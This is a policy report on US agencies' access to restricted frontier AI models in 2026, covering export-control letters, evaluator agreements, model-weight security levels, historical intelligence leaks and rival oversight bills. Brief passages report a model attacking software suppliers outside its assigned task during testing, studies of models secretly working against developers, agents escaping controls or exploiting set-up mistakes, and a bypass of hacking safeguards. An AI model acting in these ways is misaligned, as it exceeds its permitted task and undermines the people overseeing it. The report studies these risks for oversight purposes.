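DOE wanted Mythos mainly to protect the electricity grid. An administration official told Axios that DOE officials were "worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid" and did not share the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. According to Axios's *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the model could help the department find vulnerabilities at power companies and local governments. This is security work rather than science, although DOE could assign some of it to its laboratories.

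By late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt Mythos despite the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation, but in early June several agencies' technology chiefs were still waiting. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) quotes one person who described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and said that many chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked" while companies used the model. The article's sources blamed the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy. Anthropic had briefed the technology chiefs itself in May because no one in the White House had done so.

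All the sources were anonymous, and Defense One does not identify their agencies, so the complaints may not have come from DOE. One person defended the White House office, which had sometimes lobbied for wider access. The same person pointed out that an agency would still have to check each flaw Mythos found and decide what to do about it.

If the prohibition was as general as the first source claimed, it had much the same effect as the President's February order to stop using Claude. A court had since suspended that order, so civilian agencies could legally use Anthropic's models. The White House could still stop them with an informal instruction, which left Anthropic with nothing in writing to challenge in court.

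CISA finally received full access to Mythos Preview in June, but the White House had not yet told the agency how it could use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

### What NSA did with Mythos

Axios first reported on 19 April that NSA was using Mythos. At the time, the Pentagon, to which NSA belongs, was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Axios concluded that the government's need for cyber security was outweighing the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic. Another of its sources said other intelligence agencies used the model too.

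The best-documented use is defensive. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, cited NSA's director as saying that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Many people online took this to mean that the model had attacked the government. A US official later told a journalist at *The Economist* that Warner had misunderstood and that NSA's own testers had been looking for weaknesses in internal networks as part of an authorised exercise. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) gives both accounts. According to Small Wars Journal, it was unconfirmed whether NSA had also used Mythos to attack foreign systems.

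A weapons laboratory could use Mythos in the same way, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have their own classified networks to defend. NSA could also have tested those networks for them, in which case the laboratories would have benefited without having the model.

### The directive of 12 June

By June Anthropic had two newer models. Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, as Mythos Preview had. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned Bessent by phone that users could get round the safeguards.

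At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic disputed the reason. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow method, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* told Sy and Hudgins that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report also thought the government had overreacted.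 An administration official replied that Anthropic had known a bypass was possible and had released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release.

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

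The letter also treated letting someone use a model as an export. Commerce had advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software on a company's computers was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules cover the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, but a person who types a question to Fable 5 receives only an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a rival might collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States exempt ordinary compiled software, which a determined engineer can also take apart and copy.

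On the essay's reading, however, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. If the essay is right, a foreign physicist at Argonne who puts questions to a controlled model receives no export, but one who can open its weight files probably does.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, so the court had little time to settle the question.

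### How access returned

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, could now receive the model. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

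Fable 5 stayed offline until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter lifting it. Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions on hacking, had already returned to users the government had accepted.

The first letter disrupted NSA, among other organisations. On 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos. The agency's network testers had used it under Project Glasswing, and a US official said they no longer had access. Other parts of NSA may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements, and IBTimes UK reported that some American companies also kept Mythos Preview. The withdrawal on 30 June removed the legal obstacle to restoring NSA's access.

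### Control without hosting

The Commerce Department controlled who could use Mythos 5 by letter, and did not need the model's weights or a computer that could run it. The first letter ended everyone's access, the second restored it for a chosen group, and the third lifted the restriction. Officials wanted the first letter to exclude foreigners, but it also cut off the NSA. The letters forbade or permitted access, and none required Anthropic to supply the model to anyone.

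On the day of the second letter, OpenAI also limited access to new models, this time at the government's request. It released them first to "a small group of trusted partners" and told officials who those partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable process for future releases.

Commerce could have issued the June directive even if the Secretary of Energy had objected. DOE normally reviews export licence applications, along with the State and Defense Departments. But Jeffrey Kessler, Commerce's under secretary for export controls, said that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, according to S&P Global.

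A hosted copy would have given a weapons laboratory some protection in June. If Los Alamos had been running Mythos 5 on Venado, its isolated supercomputer, Anthropic could not have disabled the model there. Venado's users need security clearances, which normally require American citizenship, so the directive would probably not have applied to them. They could have kept working while the NSA's analysts lost access. However, a hosted copy would not have protected the laboratory from February's order to stop using Claude.

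A science laboratory would have been in a worse position. It would have lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else if it had relied on a company-run service. If it had hosted its own copy, it would have had to keep foreign staff and visitors away from the model, even though working with outside researchers is one of the main reasons to choose a science laboratory.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's outside evaluators

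In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability under its own safety rules. The version it released generally refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. It is unclear from that report whether the group includes any American agency or national laboratory. In July OpenAI had offered trusted laboratory leaders early access to selected models, so some of them may have used Astra before its release.

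Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The institute found that the model attacked software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, although this was not part of its assigned task.

By November OpenAI had also promised "deep access" to four private evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. Depending on the task, evaluators may see source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No laboratory's published agreement with a developer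 offers as much access. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and they have no public authority over it.

The table shows which public bodies had the restricted models. "Not established" means that the question is open, not that a developer or an official refused to give a laboratory access.

| Model | Dates in 2026 | Public recipients | Purpose | Form of access | National laboratory on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
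| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited release in April; CISA in June | NSA, CISA, Britain's AI Security Institute and, reportedly, CAISI | Finding flaws in government systems; testing the model | Metered service for Project Glasswing partners; other agencies' terms not established | Not established |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Disabled 12 June; partly restored 26 June; controls lifted 30 June | Parts of NSA before the directive; unnamed agencies from 26 June | Finding and repairing flaws | Anthropic could disable it; details not established | Not established |
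| GPT-6 Astra with full cyber abilities | September | Britain's AI Security Institute, before release; American recipients not established | Testing the model | Tests with OpenAI's filters switched off | Not established |

The laboratories' access to ordinary commercial models, through the Genesis Mission's Model Access Gateway and other services, is better documented.

### CAISI's agreements and its independence

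The TRAINS taskforce advises CAISI on the tests it runs under its agreements with developers. The taskforce includes people from DOE and its laboratories, so a laboratory scientist could have helped design a test of Mythos without using the model. When asked whether his export-control bureau had done its own analysis before the June directive, Kessler said such assessments were CAISI's job. He did not disclose what CAISI had found, and the letter to Anthropic did not include it.

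Wider testing followed under the executive order of 2 June, which encourages developers to submit powerful models to the government for 30 days before release. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the order's voluntary framework for testing hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It did not publish the framework or the measures it would use, or say when companies would start taking part (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not check which agencies would see new models, or whether DOE would be one of them.

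In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official documents (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026). In November, the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (carried by PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A White House that wants a model released or blocked could put pressure on the people testing it, which matters to developers deciding what to show the center and to anyone relying on its findings.

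Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an automated summary of that reporting, adds that the center had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its regular assessments and received $10 million a year. If the figure is right, the center's budget is about 0.4% of the $2.3 billion that Livermore alone received for weapons activities in 2025. The laboratories have far more computers and specialists for testing, but the center has the agreements with developers.

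CAISSI still produced guidance. On 16 October it published ten practices for companies whose AI agents might escape their controls during training or testing. One is to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a system's set-up. CAISSI wrote the practices with CISA and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Reports had named the same three American agencies among the users of Mythos Preview.

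### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's approach to advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon research chief who had negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the announcement in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

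None of the four leaders is from DOE, although the department runs the government's largest programme of AI for science. The appointment gave the head of the intelligence agencies the lead on AI policy but did not give those agencies any company's model. The Force's published tasks are to coordinate policy and review how agencies learn of hacks and system failures. It has no stated power to hold models or decide who receives them.

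In the Force's first public work, its members met on 3 December with six companies that had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They will also aim to have independent committees of their boards review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

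The Force also has to recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing AI. It has 120 days to report, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. They could cover which agencies should see new models first.

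## How well each kind of agency has kept secrets

A host with an unreleased model's weights has to stop anyone else from copying them. A thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody could retrieve the copy. The national laboratories, the NSA and the CIA have long held secrets that foreign governments wanted, and all of them have had serious security failures. Those failures are some evidence of how well they would guard a model.

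### What a host has to defend against

RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. These methods range from guessing a password to bribing an employee or sending armed men into the building. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
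|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; logs of sensitive activity; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
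| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks; supervision of everyone with access; eight layers |

An SL2 system offers little protection against the host's own staff, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. SL4 limits how fast data can leave, which works because frontier models are large. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. If the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need nearly 12 days to send out one terabyte, which gives the guards time to notice.

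The experts largely agreed on the lower security levels but not on the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of their detailed requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

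The placements below are judgements based on these requirements, not RAND ratings. An isolated classified machine such as Venado could plausibly reach SL4, since it has guards, cleared users and the network isolation required even for SL5. But isolation does not stop an administrator from copying files onto a portable drive. OpenAI's weights arrived at Los Alamos in briefcases, and without strict controls someone could carry them out the same way. Without those controls, a classified machine would not meet even SL3.

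A well-run science laboratory with internet-connected computers could plausibly reach SL3. It would probably need a separate, isolated system to go further, because RAND considers off-the-shelf products and standard methods insufficient to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

The developer keeps its own copy, so a thief can attack whichever copy is easier to steal. If the developer is at SL3 and the laboratory at SL2, hosting makes theft easier. If the laboratory is at SL4, hosting adds less risk, but the developer's copy is no safer.

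### The laboratories: Los Alamos, the Rudman panel and SharePoint

In March 1999 Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, dismissed the scientist Wen Ho Lee during an investigation into whether China had obtained an American warhead design. Investigators found that he had copied nuclear-weapons programs from a classified system to an unclassified one and onto portable tapes. This exposed a serious failure to control copying. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling the information but never charged him with giving it to China. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for his harsh detention before trial.

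A congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox made the broader accusation that China had obtained secrets about seven types of American warhead. President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, chaired by former senator Warren Rudman, to investigate security at the weapons laboratories. Its four-member panel worked for 90 days, according to the Arms Control Association.

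*Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, found that DOE's counterintelligence work, which is meant to detect foreign spies, had been "grossly underfunded" from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. DOE headquarters had at best a strained relationship with the FBI, and staff who ignored security rules seldom faced consequences. Officials and computer users were still telling the board about security gaps a few weeks before publication. According to Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999), the board concluded that the weapons laboratories' networks remained "riddled with vulnerabilities".

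Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had resisted a reorganisation and said he would recommend vetoing one proposed bill. The Rudman report changed the debate, according to AIP. In October 1999 Congress created NNSA to run the nuclear-weapons programme. The reform gave the weapons laboratories a clearer chain of command, but that does not by itself prevent someone from copying files.

Lapses have continued at NNSA sites. In September 2025, DOE's enforcement office told the contractor that runs the Nevada National Security Sites that it intended to investigate the processing of classified information on unapproved computers at a facility in Santa Barbara, California (Department of Energy, *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC*, 2025). The facility is not one of the 17 national laboratories, and the notice is not a finding of guilt.

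Hackers broke into NNSA in July 2025 through a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a program for storing and sharing documents, that Microsoft had not yet fully fixed. DOE's press secretary, quoted by Cyber Daily, said the attack began to affect the department on 18 July. He said very few systems were affected, partly because most of the department used Microsoft's cloud service instead of running its own SharePoint servers.

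A person with knowledge of the intrusion said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025). This is reassuring but does not show that the hackers took nothing. Exchange Monitor reported that Microsoft had identified three Chinese groups that had exploited SharePoint flaws since 7 July and was still investigating whether others had done so, which does not establish who entered NNSA's systems. The weights of o3 had reached Los Alamos by then, but no public evidence links the intrusion to them.

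### The intelligence agencies: Snowden, the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed a large number of classified documents. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) found that he had used his powers as a systems administrator to search colleagues' personal drives, and had obtained their security credentials by misleading them. He had been downloading documents in bulk since 12 July 2012, and no one had stopped him.

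The committee put the total at more than 1.5 million documents. The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016) called that figure one of the report's more controversial claims. The committee did not interview Snowden or question his co-workers directly, and he has not stood trial, so its account of his methods has less support than a court's findings would.

NSA drew up a list of security improvements after the disclosures. Four were still unfinished in August 2016, according to the House Intelligence Committee. That month, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers appeared online and offered to sell NSA hacking tools, many of which it later published. *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up* (Abdollah and Tucker, 2019) reports that the United States believes North Korea and Russia used the tools in attacks that damaged businesses, hospitals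 and cities around the world.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. According to Fortune (2016), investigators presumed that the group had links to the Russian government but had no conclusive proof. Two criminal cases showed how easily secrets could leave the NSA, but neither explained this leak.

Harold Martin, a contractor, took classified material home from the late 1990s until his arrest in August 2016. Agents found 50 terabytes of information at his property. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving any of it to others, and the Shadow Brokers kept publishing after his arrest. He was sentenced to nine years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*.

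Nghia Hoang Pho, a developer in the NSA unit that broke into foreign networks, took top-secret material home between 2010 and 2015. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) reports that Russian state hackers then stole NSA tools from his personal computer. The Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison* confirms that he kept the material at home but does not mention a Russian theft.

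The cause of the CIA's largest loss is much clearer. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing files on the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software developer, of stealing them. Evidence at his trial showed he had restored administrator powers that his managers had taken away, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

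Schulte had been caught giving himself powers over a project he no longer worked on. Managers tried to remove his access, but he had secretly left an administrator session open on a server. On 20 April 2016, after his colleagues had gone home, he used that session to copy the backups of the unit's entire archive and delete hundreds of log files.

The CIA's own *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that the network had passed its official security approval and met every CIA requirement. Yet users shared administrator passwords, nobody monitored what they did, and the unit had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA could tell only that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It did not discover the theft until WikiLeaks announced it nearly a year later.

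The network's "Gold" folder, which contained final versions of all the tools, was better protected than the rest. The CIA concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because its several terabytes were harder to export. A frontier model's weights may be similarly large. But Martin accumulated 50 terabytes over two decades, so size gives little protection unless someone monitors the data being taken out.

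### Comparing the agencies' failures

| Failure | Who was responsible | Kind of system | What the person or group took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1999 | Insider | Classified | Weapons programs, copied to an open system and tapes; no proof that they reached China |
| NSA, 2013 | Insider, a contractor | Classified | More than 1.5 million documents, by the House committee's disputed count |
| NSA, 2016–17 | Not publicly established | Not publicly established | Hacking tools |
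| CIA, 2016 | Insider, an employee | Classified, separate from the main CIA network | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes, including hacking tools |
| NNSA, 2025 | Outside hackers | Document-sharing software open to attack from outside | Nothing sensitive or classified, as far as is known |

NNSA's minor loss in 2025 and the CIA's huge one in 2016 don't show that the laboratories are safer, because the two breaches were of different kinds. Outside hackers attacked ordinary document software at NNSA, while Schulte worked for the CIA and already had access to a secret network. The closest laboratory case to his theft is Lee's copying at Los Alamos, since Lee was also a trusted employee who moved files out of a classified system.

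Neither the laboratories nor the intelligence agencies kept secrets well. The intelligence agencies' known losses were larger and did more proven harm, because the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks published the material they obtained. But the Rudman panel's criticisms of the laboratories closely resemble the CIA's criticisms of itself. In both places, staff put their work ahead of security and managers let them.

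Nearly all laboratory staff work for contractors, as Snowden and Martin did. That probably matters less to security than how much a person can copy and whether anyone is watching. Schulte and Pho were government employees, and all four had clearances.

The number of ordinary users is also a poor guide to the risk. None of the roughly 10,000 people with access to Claude at Livermore could download its weights, and staff can question o3 on Venado without opening its files. The risk comes from the much smaller group who administer the machine or handle the weights directly. Snowden and Schulte both had administrator powers. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to a model's weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought that was unnecessary or impossible. Neither Los Alamos nor NSA has published how many people have access to any model's weights, so outsiders cannot compare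 the two.

The only well-known leaks of leading models' weights came from companies, not a government. RAND cites one from Meta in 2023 and arguably another from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both companies had shared their models with outsiders, Meta with researchers who applied for access and Mistral with early customers. These leaks suggest that giving weights to more recipients increases the risk of a leak, whichever agency the recipients belong to.

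### The cost of openness

The science laboratories are useful partly because visiting scientists, including many from abroad, can work there. A laboratory could keep a model's weights on a locked machine and let visitors send the model questions, which is enough for most uses. For example, a chemist at Argonne could test the model's advice on a catalyst without access to the weights.

This arrangement works less well for retraining a model or studying its internal workings, which require much closer access to the weights. The laboratory would have to limit that work to a small group on supervised machines, and visiting scientists would be the hardest to include. Such measures were among the most controversial in RAND's study because experts expected them to harm productivity and collaboration.

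Guarding a model's weights would not protect everything a visitor might learn. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that people can pick up some of the know-how behind a model from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A developer that sent engineers to a science laboratory to install a new model would have to worry about their casual conversations as well as access to the files. At Los Alamos, the engineers could talk with cleared colleagues inside a secure building, although clearances did not stop Snowden or Schulte from leaking secrets.

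The problem of running secret and open research in one department came up repeatedly in the Rudman report and the Senate hearings that followed, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999). For frontier models, the practical answer may be to split the work, with unreleased weights on isolated machines at the weapons laboratories and company-run services at the science laboratories. Most outside scientists could not then examine an unreleased model closely, though independent scrutiny is one of the main reasons to give it to a laboratory.

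### Thefts that remain secret

These few cases cannot show which agency would guard a model best. They are mostly thefts that became public because someone published the stolen files. The CIA admitted that it might never have known about Schulte's theft if he had secretly given its tools to a foreign state. A foreign spy at Los Alamos or NSA would have good reason to keep a theft secret, so an agency with no known losses may have excellent security or poor monitoring.

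Governments also choose what to disclose. Only part of the CIA task force's report is public. According to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, a redacted excerpt became evidence in a court case, and Wyden then obtained it from the Department of Justice. Congress and the President ordered public reviews of NSA and the laboratories but left much of the evidence classified. An agency that faces more inquiries will look worse than one whose failures stay secret, even if its security is the same.

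The totals also don't account for how often each agency was attacked. Foreign services may have tried much harder to enter NSA than Argonne. If so, a small number of losses at Argonne would be little guide to how well it could protect a model that every major intelligence service wanted. Most of the evidence is also old. The Rudman panel described laboratories as they were before NNSA existed, and NSA and the CIA have had years to fix the faults their inquiries found. Attackers have improved too. NSA testers used Mythos to look for weaknesses in classified networks in 2026, and a rival state with a similar model could do the same.

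## The arguments over which agency should receive frontier models

Two bills before Congress would send frontier models to DOE for testing. Rival proposals would rely on CAISI, in the Commerce Department, or on NSA, in the Pentagon. In their research on AI-assisted seizures of power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour giving several bodies access. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills, and the only plan in force was an executive order that developers can choose not to follow.

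### The proposals and their prospects

| Proposal | Who proposed it, and when | Main recipient or judge of models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, 29 September 2025 | DOE | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| ATOMIC Act | Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, July 2026 | DOE's national laboratories | In the House; no vote known |
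| Great American AI Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, 4 June 2026 | CAISI | A draft, parts of which its sponsors have tried to pass separately |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | House bill, before the Science Committee in June 2026 | CAISI | Committee debated amendments in late June; no floor vote known |
| Executive Order 14409 | President Trump, 2 June 2026 | NSA, with other security agencies | In force, but voluntary for developers |
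| American AI Security Act | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, 10 November 2026 | NSA | In two House committees |
| *AI-enabled coups* | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025 | Several bodies | A research recommendation, not a bill |

Bills that the present Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends in January 2027. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections.

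Senate negotiators were discussing a different plan, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

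The elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to support one. Trump has said that existing law gives the government enough power over technology companies, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. The law firm briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

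### What the DOE bills would require

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give DOE 90 days to start a testing programme. The programme would cover AI systems whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy their code, training data and model weights. A company that refused, or that released a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

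The duty to take part begins before release, because the bill covers any developer that takes steps to start a training run on that scale. DOE could therefore request the weights of a model that only the developer's staff had used. No laboratory's published agreement includes such a right.

The bill would not let DOE block a model for performing badly. A developer that had joined the programme and supplied what the Secretary requested could lawfully release a dangerous system. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so it is unclear whether a company could release a model while DOE was still examining it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalties, and predicts that it will become active regulation.

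DOE would get no new money for this work. According to the AGORA database's summary, the earlier *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have combined AI research with risk evaluation and provided $2.4 billion a year for five years. That bill lapsed. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would last seven years. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and update it every year after that. The programme would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage AI that exceeds human abilities, including possible nationalisation.

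The text does not mention the national laboratories or NNSA. A Secretary could assign the tests to Livermore, Argonne or a new office in Washington. That choice would largely determine who could see the weights and how much of the work was secret.

The ATOMIC Act is narrower and does name the laboratories. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, they would test whether a model can produce sensitive nuclear information, bypass its own safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably in high-stakes situations. The bill would apply only to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, so a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt. The companies it covers could no longer decline the tests and would have to provide secure access and technical information. DOE would report to Congress within a year and then annually.

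### The case for CAISI

CAISI already receives models before release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so all five major American developers were taking part in its voluntary tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow tests in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies join.

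CAISI has little authority, however, because no law requires developers or other officials to act on what it finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the June export controls, but that its findings had little effect on the decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that Britain's AI Security Institute found, but none that CAISI found.

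Money is part of the reason. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, including half of a two-year $10 million loan, while the British institute had almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. The Great American AI Act would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. It would also have DOE, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a shared AI testing programme, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most House spending rules allowed.

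That second bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Transformer's sources said some members of the House Science Committee had considered moving it to DOE, the Pentagon or the State Department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may not put safety first. DOE has national-security expertise and large computers. Moving CAISI there would put its agreements and the laboratories' equipment under one department, but Transformer did not expect it to happen soon.

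### The case for NSA

Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the central technical decision to NSA's director, who uses a classified set of tests to determine which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they supply the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order puts the Treasury, NSA and CISA in charge, with NIST in a consulting role. It does not name DOE, although DOE could take part as one of the "other agencies".

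The argument for NSA is that it knows the methods that capable foreign hackers use to attack networks and can compare a model with secret tools that civilian testers are not allowed to see. Gottheimer also argues that private testing organisations do not have enough capacity or security clearances to replace government reviews.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make NSA testing compulsory. Developers would have to give NSA a covered model before release and again before deploying a substantially changed version, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to test for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer could generally release the model only after following NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

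The bill would therefore give NSA more power over a release than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give DOE. But a company that kept its strongest model for its own staff instead of releasing it would not need NSA's approval, whereas DOE could ask for that model under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

The main objection to NSA is that it both writes the standard and judges whether it has been met. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that under the June order nobody outside the process can catch NSA's mistakes. It proposes independent assessors from research centres that already do cyber work for the Pentagon, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, though an extra assessor would add time and cost.

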